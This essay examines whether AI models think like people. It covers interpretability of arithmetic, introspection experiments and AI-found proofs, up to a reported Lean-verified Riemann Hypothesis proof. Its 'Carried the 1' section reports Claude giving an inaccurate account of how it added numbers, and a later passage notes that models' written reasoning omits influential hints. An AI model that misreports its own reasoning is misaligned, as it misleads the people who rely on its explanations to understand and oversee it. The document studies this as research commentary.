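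Da Pelo and colleagues propose a score for how plausible a system is as a model of the mind. Half of the score depends on whether the system's structure fits what psychologists believe about human thinking, a quarter on the range of tasks it covers, and a quarter on how well it matches human performance, including errors and response times. These weights largely determine how much a model like Centaur can gain from good predictions, so the researchers also tried others. Oddly, the formula for response times gives half marks to a system that answers instantly, but only a tenth to one that takes ten times as long as a person.

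Researchers can test more directly whether a resemblance matters by disabling the parts of a model that most resemble the brain and checking whether the model can still do the task. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) reports such a test on 17 language models with 3 to 72 billion weights. The models had to continue patterns such as AAABAAA, where the next letter is B. An *attention head* is a component that determines how much each earlier token influences the processing of the current one. The researchers compared the heads' activations with electrical activity recorded from the scalps of people working on the same kind of puzzle. They then disabled the heads whose activations were most like the human recordings and, separately, the heads that contributed most to the correct answer.

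Disabling the brain-like heads hurt performance, but far less than disabling the answer-producing heads did. According to ETV Bharat's *AI 'Brain' May Look Like Our Own* (2026), removing the top 12.5 per cent of the answer-producing heads lowered accuracy by up to 42.6 percentage points more than removing heads at random.

The brain-like heads were of two main kinds. "Novelty heads" focus on the element that stands out, such as the single B, much as people's eyes do, and removing them barely affected the models' performance. "Repetition heads" focus on the repeated As and help the model represent the abstract pattern. Removing them reduced performance slightly. The researchers concluded that resemblance to the brain mostly reflects how a model reads the puzzle and only slightly reflects how it solves it.

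Removing the answer-producing heads hurt performance most, as expected, since the researchers had selected them for their contribution to the answer. More informatively, a head's similarity to the brain was hardly related to that contribution. This doesn't prove that people and models solve the puzzle differently, because electrodes on the scalp pick up a blurred mixture of signals and may record people's reaction to a surprising letter more clearly than the reasoning that follows. Still, the study weakens the case for treating Centaur's match with brain scans as evidence about how it chooses, because Binz and colleagues measured only correlations.

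### Do capable models converge?

There is also a broader argument that AI could come to resemble the human mind without being trained to copy people. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and others proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the idea that increasingly capable models tend towards a shared statistical picture of reality, even if they learned from different kinds of data and for different purposes. The name refers to Plato's view that the things we perceive are imperfect appearances of a deeper reality. Photographs and sentences both carry information about the same world, so a network trained on one might arrive at much the same picture of it as a network trained on the other.

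Researchers can test this by giving photographs to a vision network and their captions to a language model. If the photographs of a violin and a cello produce similar activations in the vision network, their captions should produce similar activations in the language model. However, some measures of similarity are misleading for large models. When a network represents each item with thousands of numbers, even randomly placed items are all nearly the same distance apart, so two unrelated arrangements can look alike.

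*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) corrected for the size of the models. According to Pierucci and colleagues, the evidence that models share an overall picture then became much weaker, but the models still matched in which items they placed close together. For example, two models might both place violins near cellos and trout near salmon, yet differ in whether they place musical instruments closer to fish or to furniture. Gröger and colleagues call the more modest claim, that models share close neighbours, the *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis*.

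*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that a correlation between two models' activations cannot establish that the models represent the same thing, however good the statistics. Suppose some activations in a network rise for dogs and also for foxes in poor light. They might represent "dog" and sometimes be wrong, or represent "dog, or fox in poor light" and always be right. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and a correlation cannot resolve it because it fits both readings. The paper suggests looking instead at how a system uses its representations in a task.

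Pierucci and colleagues also point out that two models could agree with each other but not with people, by converging on a distinction for which people have no concept. In Chen and Bonner's vision networks, however, the two kinds of agreement occurred together.

Even if people and machines fully shared a representation, they could use it differently, just as a child and a pocket calculator can add the same digits by different steps. To compare these procedures, researchers have to trace the steps, as they have begun to do for addition in language models.

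## How language models add numbers, and how they say they do it

Addition is a convenient task for tracing a network's steps, because people know several ways of doing it and can check any answer. The clearest results concern *modular addition*, in which counting starts again at 0 when it reaches a fixed number, called the modulus, much as clock hours start again after 12. With a modulus of 7, 5 + 4 equals 2, because 9 is 2 more than 7.

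Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small network on addition with a modulus of 113. It received every number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 5 comes after 4. The researchers trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. After about 1,400 passes through these, the network had memorised them but still did badly on the others. After roughly 10,000 passes it began to get nearly all the others right, so it could no longer be relying on a stored list, as Block's imagined machine does. Nanda and colleagues worked out from its weights and activations how it was computing the answers.

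### Adding by turning round a circle

The network places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock face. It represents a number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is the angle between one number and the next. To add b, it uses the school formula for the cosine of two angles added together, and the matching formula for the sine:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

It then gives each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

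With a modulus of 7, w is 2π/7, a seventh of a full turn, or about 51.4 degrees. The number 5 is therefore at 257.1 degrees and 4 is at 205.7. These angles add up to 462.9 degrees, which is one full turn plus 102.9 degrees, the angle for 2. The candidate answer 2 scores 1, and its neighbours 1 and 3 score about 0.62.

A lead of 0.38 leaves room for small errors, but with 113 numbers on the circle the neighbours score 0.998, and a small error in the activations could make the network choose the wrong number. The network reduces this risk by using several circles, each with a different angle between successive numbers, so that numbers close together on one circle can be far apart on another. In the small example, adding a second circle with twice the angle raises the lead from 0.38 to 1.60.

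| Candidate for 5 + 4, modulus 7 | Score with w = 2π/7 | Score with w = 4π/7 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

Nanda and colleagues' network placed the numbers from 0 to 112 on five circles. The numbers go around these circles 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times, and this count is called the circle's *frequency*. A candidate answer that is 8 away from the right one scores 0.998 on the circle with frequency 14, which is almost perfect. But it scores −0.990 on the circle with frequency 35, which nearly cancels the first score. A candidate 16 away scores high on both of these circles, but gets a negative score on the circle with frequency 52.

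The researchers checked this account by interfering with the network. They replaced the activations of 433 of its 512 hidden units with values calculated from sines and cosines, and its accuracy did not change. Removing any one of the five frequencies from its output greatly increased its error, while keeping only those five reduced the error by 70 per cent. Four more networks, trained from other random starting points, used the same procedure with three or four frequencies each. The frequencies differed between networks, as AlphaZero's most common openings did.

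People do not add small numbers by turning them into angles and scoring 113 candidates at once, so both the network's representation and its procedure are unlike human cognition. A person with a table of cosines could still carry out each of these steps. The method gives the network no advantage over people, since anyone who can add and subtract can do the same sums.

Not every network trained on this task uses exactly this procedure. Zhong and others named it the *clock* in 2023 and found an alternative, which they called the *pizza*. According to *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), the clock adds the two angles, while the pizza adds the two points on the circle as if they were arrows. With 5 and 4, the combined arrow points halfway between them, at 4.5, and the rest of the network has to double that angle to reach 9, which is the same place on the circle as 2. *Uncovering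 a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the two are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm, so whether they count as different procedures depends on how detailed the description is.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) finds that a network doing modular multiplication reduces it to addition, much as people once did with tables of logarithms. With a modulus of 7, for example, 5 is the fifth power of 3 and 4 is the fourth. Adding the exponents gives the ninth power, which is 6, the remainder when 5 × 4 = 20 is divided by 7. The paper argues that the network's method at first seemed much messier because it was analysed with mathematics suited to addition. A procedure can therefore look incomprehensible only because nobody has yet found the right way to describe it.

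### Numbers on a spiral

Language models learn to add as a by-product of predicting text, and they might do it quite differently from people. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) examined three models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. It found that all three represent a number as a *helix*, a spiral like a winding staircase. The height rises steadily with the number, while the position around the staircase repeats at regular intervals. The models' version combines one height with four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers.

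Each circle keeps track of a remainder. Here is what the circles hold for the sum that the child and the calculator did at the start, 36 + 59:

| Circle repeats every | 36 | 59 | Sum | What this says of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | It is odd |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 | It is 95, or close to it |

The last circle could in principle be enough, but 94 and 96 score 0.998 on it, almost as high as the right answer, 95. The model therefore needs the faster circles to separate 95 from its neighbours, as the small network does. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that models use circles for accuracy, just as people calculate with decimal digits instead of a slide rule.

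A pattern in the activations might play no part in the calculation, as with the probes of AlphaZero. To test whether the helix does, the researchers used *activation patching*. They ran GPT-J on one sum, then ran it on another with a different first number, and replaced its activations for that number with the ones from the first sum. If those activations matter, the model should shift towards the first sum's answer. Inserting the complete activations raised that answer's score by 8.34 on average at the most effective layer. Inserting only the fitted helix, which needs nine quantities per number, raised it by 7.21, while an equally large formula built from powers of the number raised it by 3.09. Erasing the helix from the activations worsened the model's performance about as much as erasing all the activations for that number. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effects,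 so the formula's flexibility alone does not explain the result.

In GPT-J, components in the earlier middle layers carry the two helices to the position of the equals sign, layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model uses the cosine formula to combine the two helices into one, but they could not isolate this central step.

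This mechanism doesn't make the models good at arithmetic. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent of the sums right, Pythia 77.2 per cent and Llama 98.0 per cent, and all three did worse with larger numbers. A careful ten-year-old would probably do better than GPT-J or Pythia. These are small models, the oldest from 2021, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. But they clearly show that a model can work in an unfamiliar way without having superhuman skill.

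Models use the same machinery for questions that do not look like sums. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B adds hours, days and months. When asked which month comes six months after August, the model appears to add 8 and 6 in base 10 to get 14, then convert this to February, although it could in theory count around a circle of twelve months. The study traced the addition to 28 neurons. A person might well go through 14 too, so the model's overall steps are familiar here, but the way it adds 8 and 6 is not.

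### Two paths to 95

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines the same sum in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in 2024, and works backward from the answer to what produced it. The researchers trained a substitute network that approximately reproduces the model's activations with 30 million components, each of which tends to respond to something a person can name. They could then diagram which components influenced which on the way to an answer.

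For 36 + 59, the diagram contains two main paths that run side by side:

- One path estimates the size. Components for "a number near 36" and "a number near 60" activate one for "the sum is near 92".
- The other path finds the last digit. Components for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate one for "the sum ends in 5".

Neither is sufficient alone, but together they settle the matter, because 95 is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

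Lindsey and colleagues note that the model, like many people, has memorised the addition table for single digits. People also estimate, as the model does. But a child who adds in columns gets the tens digit by adding 3, 5 and the carried 1, while the model's diagram has no separate step for carrying, because the estimate of the sum's size already allows for it.

The diagram describes the substitute network, so the team tested it on the real model by suppressing components and checking the answer. When they suppressed "ends in 6", the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit but the last digit of 9 + 9. This is what one would expect if the paths are separate. The result of suppressing "ends in 9" fits less well, because the model answered 91 and the same logic would give 92.

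They also found that the component for adding 6 and 9 is active in texts with no plus sign, such as a list of references that cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model predicted the year of publication, 1995, which is 1959 + 36, where 1959 is the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced the component for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is strong evidence that the component does arithmetic wherever a text requires it, rather than just recognising arithmetic questions.

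It is much weaker evidence about how language models work in general. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also say that the cases they published are the successes, and that even in these their findings capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

### One procedure or several

Researchers disagree over whether any of this is an algorithm. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) argues that language models add using a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each apply a rule of thumb and the model gives the answer with the most combined support. Kantamneni and Tegmark think the models use a single algorithm, the clock.

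The two accounts are probably closer than they sound. A circle of ten records that "the sum ends in 5", and a coarse reading of the helix's height or largest circle gives "the sum is near 92". A neuron that responds to one part of the helix would seem to follow a rule of thumb if someone studied neurons one at a time. Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that the clock may be "one method of an ensemble", and the helix for the sum explained less of Llama's behaviour than of the other models'. Several procedures can coexist, since *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) cites evidence that even small networks can run more than one algorithm for modular addition in parallel.

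*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) calls the carry an essential part of addition, and questions whether models really rely on the mechanisms found so far or whether these are only incidental. It mentions work from 2025 that detected carries in a model's activations but did not show that the model used them. This objection seems weak for two-digit sums, because a good enough estimate of the sum's size makes a separate carry unnecessary. It is stronger for long numbers, because an estimate would have to be accurate to within a few units in several billion to determine every digit of a ten-digit sum. A model that gets such sums right presumably needs some other method.

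There are signs that language models represent the carry. *The Shape of Addition* (2026), which studies sums of several numbers, found that a model's activations for the same output digit fall into separate strands according to the carry from the column to the right. *Close enough?* (2026) describes an earlier study in which mistakes in ten-digit sums tended to be off by one. The proposed explanation is that the model holds the carry as a continuous quantity, and noise sometimes pushes it over the boundary between one digit and the next. A child who forgets a carry also gets a digit wrong by one, so the size of the error alone would not show which process caused it. But if the model's mistakes come from noise in a continuous quantity rather than a slip of memory, they should occur when that quantity is close to a boundary.

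Tracing a model's steps can help researchers predict its answers. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that if researchers know a general addition circuit controls Llama 3.1 8B's output, they have reason to expect right answers to sums nobody has tested. A record of past successes gives much less assurance. Opponents found ways to beat KataGo, for example, despite its strong record at Go. Knowing the circuit helps only while the model keeps using it, so researchers have to check that it does on each new kind of problem.

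### "Carried the 1"

After Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 95, Lindsey and colleagues asked it how it got that answer. It replied that it added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to make 9. This is the method taught in school and the calculator's method in the first table. The researchers also traced how the model produced the answer in that conversation, and found the same two paths as before.

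The reply describes a correct way to do the sum, but not the way the model did it. Lindsey and colleagues attribute this mismatch to the model having learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to explain addition from texts in which people describe carrying the 1. Its own method of adding, which no text in its training describes, emerged because training adjusted its weights to improve its predictions. The model therefore reproduces a person's explanation and answer, but not the person's method of calculating.

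A model that could describe its own steps should at least be able to do so when asked, and this one gave no sign of it in this exchange. The question was arguably ambiguous, though, because someone who asks how you got 95 may want to be shown that the answer is right, and the school method does that well. The exchange is also a single example from one small model.

People also misreport their reasons. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published the standard work on this in 1977. According to the summary in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), participants in classic experiments confidently gave reasons that demonstrably had not caused their choices. Even a correct report doesn't prove that someone has looked inward. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) mentions research in which people who seemed to know what they had memorised were partly judging by how familiar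 it felt.

The comparison is partly fair, because in both cases a plausible explanation replaces the true one without the speaker noticing. But people can probably report column addition more accurately, since someone who carries a 1 has to hold it in mind for a moment and can usually say so. Newell and Simon's think-aloud method depended on such steps. The model's two paths produced an answer while it processed a single token, leaving no intermediate words for it to read back.

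### Can a model observe its own states?

Claude's wrong account of its addition does not show that models can never report what happens inside them. But even a correct report may be based on something other than the model's internal state. Philosophers say that a person has *privileged access* to a mental state if she can know it in a way that others cannot. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you can notice without watching your own behaviour. It contrasts this with a language model that correctly named its own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words. The evidence was in a sentence the model had just written, so another reader could have found it too.

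In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tried to rule out such clues. He took the pattern of activations that represents a known concept, added it to a model's activations while the model was doing something else, and asked the model whether it noticed anything. The concept appeared nowhere in the text, so the model could not get it by reading. In some conditions, models detected the added pattern and named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models he tested, generally did best. He concluded that current models have "some functional introspective awareness" of their internal states.

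Singh and colleagues accept that this test requires privileged access but think it shows less than it seems to. In Lindsey's trials, "someone has altered my activations" and "something unusual is going on" were true on exactly the same occasions, so a model that could detect only the second would seem to detect the first. They therefore added trials in which the prompt's text pushed the model towards a concept without anyone altering its activations. Four openly available models often reported interference in these trials too, even after being told explicitly how the two cases differ. The Claude model from the original study was not available to outsiders, so it is unknown whether it would have done better. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) likewise concludes that such detection does not depend on which concept is inserted.

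Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which a model is given texts labelled according to its own activations and learns to predict the labels for new texts. Simple classifiers given only the input did as well as the models. When the researchers used labels that still depended on the activations but no longer matched any meaning in the text, the models did little better than always guessing the more common label. They had apparently been learning about the texts rather than about themselves.

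They set a second condition, which is harder to meet. A model that introspects in the strong sense must represent its own states as states, and not just react to them. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded some total, and it would often be right, but few people would say that it was observing itself. We cannot tell from behaviour alone whether a language model does more than this. Lindsey's functional claim is more modest and does not depend on this condition.

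Other experiments give conflicting evidence on whether models have insight into themselves. Binder and others trained a model to predict its own behaviour in imagined situations, and it did so better than a second model trained on the same record of the first model's behaviour. Song and others asked models whether sentences were grammatical, and found that each model's answers matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the overall results "mixed", and adds that models' written reasoning often leaves out a hint that influenced the answer.

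The experiment closest to the addition case is by Plunkett and others (2025). As Singh and colleagues describe it, the researchers trained models to make choices by giving randomly chosen weights to different considerations. The models could then report those weights accurately, although no human text contained them. A model's account of how it decides can therefore sometimes be correct. Plunkett and others caution that the models may have been reporting stored information about themselves, without observing the decision as it happened. With ordinary arithmetic, training does little to give a model even that information. In the training text, "how did you get that?" is usually followed by an account of carrying the 1, and a model that described its two paths instead would have predicted that text less well.

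## Mathematical proofs found by AI, and whether training on human work sets a ceiling

Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1 came from texts that people wrote. Some people think that all of a language model's abilities come from such texts and therefore cannot exceed those of the people who wrote them. They argue that a model gets the best training score when it gives every possible next word the probability with which people write it, so a perfect score means perfect imitation. If mathematicians go wrong at a certain kind of step 30 per cent of the time, a perfect imitator goes wrong there just as often.

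Training on human work doesn't necessarily set a ceiling even for a model that only predicts text, because predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, made this point in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). Suppose someone multiplies 89 by 97 and writes "8,633 = 89 × 97". The writer only had to multiply, but a model that has seen only "8,633 =" has to find the factors to predict the rest. Its training score would keep improving if it became better at factoring than any writer. Training may never make it that good, but there are more practical ways to get past the ceiling.

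### Averaging out errors

Suppose three advisers each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 60 per cent of the time, independently of one another. All three are right in 21.6 per cent of cases and exactly two in 43.2 per cent, so the majority is right 64.8 per cent of the time. With 101 such advisers, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time.

A model trained on many people can benefit in the same way. If 40 per cent of players find the good move in a chess position and 12 per cent choose each of five bad ones, a model that plays moves in the same proportions finds the good move 40 per cent of the time. If it always plays the most probable move instead, it finds the good move every time, even though it learned from the same games.

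Edwin Zhang and others tested this in *Transcendence* (2024). They trained networks to continue records of online chess games, using only games by players rated no higher than a modest 1,000, 1,300 or 1,500. When they removed nearly all the randomness from the networks' choices, the first two networks played well above the best players in their training data. The third did not, which Zhang and his colleagues attributed to less variety in its training games. The same effect probably helped the image networks that matched the majority's judgement more often than individual people did.

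Averaging helps only with mistakes that people make independently. If all three advisers learned the same error from the same book, voting will not correct it. Even when their mistakes are independent, if each adviser is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right only 35.2 per cent of the time. A vote also cannot pick a move that nobody proposes.

Averaging human judgement could help even with a theorem nobody has proved, because a long proof consists of short steps, most of them of a kind that mathematicians usually get right. Someone who gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes a hundred steps without error only 37 per cent of the time. If three such people vote on every step, and their mistakes are independent, the figure rises to 97 per cent. A machine that only averaged human judgement could therefore follow a familiar kind of reasoning through more steps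 without error than any one person could, provided it had some way to find the steps.

### Learning from a checker

The ceiling argument does not apply to reinforcement learning, because the reward does not depend on resembling what people wrote. AlphaZero needed only the rules of each game, which determine who has won. In mathematics, a proof checker can similarly determine whether a proof is valid.

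The most widely used proof checker is Lean, a programming language in which people can write proofs. For example, a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even can start by writing the numbers as 2k and 2m, where k and m are whole numbers, because an even number is twice a whole number. Their sum is 2k + 2m, which equals 2(k + m), so it is also twice a whole number. Lean's *kernel*, a small program that applies the rules of logic, checks that each step follows from a definition, an axiom or an earlier step. If the proof had 2(k + m + 1) instead, the kernel would reject it. The kernel checks a proof of three million lines in the same way, so a proof can pass before anyone understands it.

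Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned from this kind of checking. Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025) reports that DeepMind converted about 80 million mathematical statements into Lean and applied reinforcement learning much as it had with AlphaZero. When AlphaProof faces a hard problem, it also generates millions of similar problems and trains on those. It solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including one that only five of 609 contestants solved. Another DeepMind system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth problem, in geometry. Sang-il Oum, a mathematician at South Korea's Institute for Basic Science, told the newspaper that the method is slow because AlphaProof has to prove any known theorem missing from Lean's library before using it.

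AlphaEvolve, another DeepMind system, scores solutions instead of checking proofs. A language model writes many programs that each construct a solution. The system keeps the best tenth, and the model writes new programs based on them, repeating this for tens of thousands of rounds. In tests on 67 problems, it mostly rediscovered the best known solutions and improved on some.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, generalize from such results. They argue that human data cannot contain discoveries people have not yet made, so AI systems will have to learn mostly from the results of their own actions. They add that a system trained to reason as people did centuries ago would have inherited the errors of that time. Felin and Holweg used a similar thought experiment, a model trained in 1633,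 to argue that AI is backward-looking, while Silver and Sutton concluded that it should stop relying on imitation.

Yang Yue and others doubted that reinforcement learning was adding as much as this suggests. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), they compared language models before and after such training, giving each up to several hundred attempts at every problem. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the original models solved more problems when given enough attempts. The following invented figures show how both results can be true.

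| | Problem A | Problem B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, 1 attempt | 5% | 2% | 3.5% |
| After training, 1 attempt | 60% | 0% | 30% |
| Before training, 200 attempts | almost 100% | 98% | 99% |
| After training, 200 attempts | almost 100% | 0% | 50% |

Yue and his colleagues concluded that the training mostly makes a model more likely to follow lines of reasoning it could already produce, and sometimes makes it lose others.

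Xumeng Wen and others replied that many of these tests ask only for a final number, which a model can reach through bad reasoning if it has hundreds of attempts. When they counted only attempts with sound reasoning, the trained models stayed ahead of the original ones. In another reply, Mingjie Liu and others at Nvidia trained a model for much longer on more varied tasks, and reported that it solved some tasks that the original model had failed on every attempt.

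The dispute depends partly on what it means to say that a model "could already" do something. A language model gives every possible text some probability, including a correct proof of any theorem that has one. AlphaZero's untrained network also gave some probability to every good move, but nobody would call it a strong player. If a model finds a proof once in a hundred attempts, training that makes it reliable has only improved an existing ability, but if it would need a trillion attempts, the training has given it a new one. A checker is useful in either case, because it can pick out the correct proof without a mathematician having to read the failed attempts.

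### From hard exercises to open problems

In September 2025, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that GPT-5 almost certainly could not write a whole research paper but could help a researcher who was stuck (quoted in Willison, 2025). Within months, AI systems were solving open problems on their own.

According to The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help*, the Swiss mathematician Johannes Schmitt reported one such solution in December. GPT-5 had used human techniques, but from a different area of algebraic geometry than people normally draw on for that type of problem.

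In February 2026, a challenge called First Proof tested this ability more systematically. Mathematicians chose ten research questions that were unlikely to be in any model's training data, and entrants had a week to solve them with AI. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the models solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help. The mathematician Daniel Litt, who analysed the results, thought it very likely that the technology was "bigger than the computer".

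How much the human contributed is often unclear, but in one case the person was an amateur, who is unlikely to have supplied expertise that specialists lacked. Liam Price, 23, used ChatGPT to solve Erdős problem 1196, one of the many questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which had been open for about 60 years. The problem concerns *primitive sets*, collections of whole numbers in which no number divides another, such as 4, 6 and 9. Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) credits ChatGPT with the main logical breakthrough, which leading mathematicians then checked.

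In May an OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures, which concerns how many pairs of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős believed that the largest possible number of such pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. In a remark published in *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's running series on mathematics and AI, the Fields medalist Tim Gowers observed that the disproof used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", but thought that no human deserved credit for the solution itself. On his view, the model used human mathematics to reach a solution that did not come from people, a distinction that the ceiling argument overlooks.

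Models improved quickly on FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult maths problems from the research institute Epoch AI. When the benchmark's hardest tier appeared in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 per cent on it. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected and slightly smaller version. This is weaker evidence of discovery than solving an open problem would be, because someone had already worked out every answer.

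On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts. Counts of the results range from 377 in Quanta Magazine to 706 in the newsletter Understanding AI. Many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors. The most important manuscript concerned the Riemann Hypothesis.

### The Riemann Hypothesis

Prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, become rarer as numbers grow. About 25 per cent of the numbers up to 100 are prime, but only 7.8 per cent of those up to a million. A simple formula gives an estimate of 78,628 primes up to a million, which is 130 more than the actual number, 78,498. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann related this error to the points where the zeta function equals zero. The *Riemann Hypothesis* is that all the zeros that matter lie on one line. If it is true, the error in counting primes up to x never grows much faster than the square root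 of x, which is 1,000 when x is a million. The *quasi-Riemann hypothesis* is the weaker claim that the error grows no faster than x raised to some fixed power below 1.

OpenAI's October release contained a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, and number theorists studied how it worked. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University says that "the vast majority of consequences" of the full hypothesis already follow from the weaker form. The proof needed no new concepts, although mathematicians had long expected that it would. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas", some of which he and Radziwiłł had developed.

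Six weeks later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the full hypothesis. The method also covered a generalised version for a larger family of functions. He published a four-page note and a Lean proof of about 17 million lines, but no ordinary mathematical paper.

Claude had already produced a partial result. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how an employee asked a research version of Claude in August to try to settle the hypothesis. It failed, but it raised the known lower limit on the proportion of zeros that lie on the line. Its first responses expressed doubt about the finding, and it completed the result only after encouragement. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said at the time that the hypothesis was no closer to a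 solution.

Alpöge's proof starts from work by Sergei Stepanov, who in 1969 found a new proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov put a limit on the number of solutions to an equation by building a polynomial with a repeated zero at each one. A polynomial of degree 6 has at most six zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a triple zero at every solution, there can be at most two solutions. The method uses derivatives to detect repeated zeros, because a repeated zero of a polynomial is also a zero of its derivative. Whole numbers have no derivative, so for decades nobody could adapt the argument to them.

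*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a note in which Alpöge describes how he and Claude got round this. Alpöge combined two ideas in a simplified problem and identified the setting in which they might work for primes. A chain of *theta lifts*, an established way of turning one highly symmetric function into another, replaced the repeated zeros. Claude suggested how long the chain should be. It needs about √X links for primes up to X, or a thousand for primes up to a million, and Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians.

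### What the Lean check established

The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language's ecosystem and its main library of mathematics, examined the proof within a day. In Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they certified four things:

- Mathlib's own statement of the Riemann Hypothesis, which experts had vetted earlier, is correct.
- Alpöge's code compiles without errors, as dozens of people had confirmed.
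- The theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
- The proof is valid, according to Lean's kernel and several other checkers.

The first and third points matter because a checker accepts any valid proof, even if it proves the wrong claim. If someone mistakenly defined "even" as "divisible by 1", Lean would certify that every number is even. According to Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, James Maynard of Oxford gave the same warning and was 98 or 99 per cent certain that the proof was correct before the communities reported.

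An author can also add an unproved assumption by declaring it an axiom. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology checked for this and confirmed that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). An extension that the company Axiom Math announced on 29 November uses three additional axioms, which stand for published theorems, so it doesn't yet meet that standard. Someone still has to confirm that the axioms match those theorems exactly.

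The checkers themselves could still be faulty. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that different people have written versions of the kernel in different programming languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others. Two of the checkers also come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof. All of them worked on an exported copy, which malicious code in Alpöge's files could not affect.

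Machines have therefore confirmed the hypothesis about as well as they can, but mathematicians have not yet accepted the proof in the usual way. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, general acceptance and a wait of at least two years.

### A correct proof that nobody had read

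For the first few days, mathematicians knew the proof was correct but not why. Alpöge admitted he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he based his account of them on a machine-written summary and warned that it "might make zero sense". One expert told Quanta Magazine that the sketch "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean code made the claim worth taking seriously. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof one doesn't fully understand.

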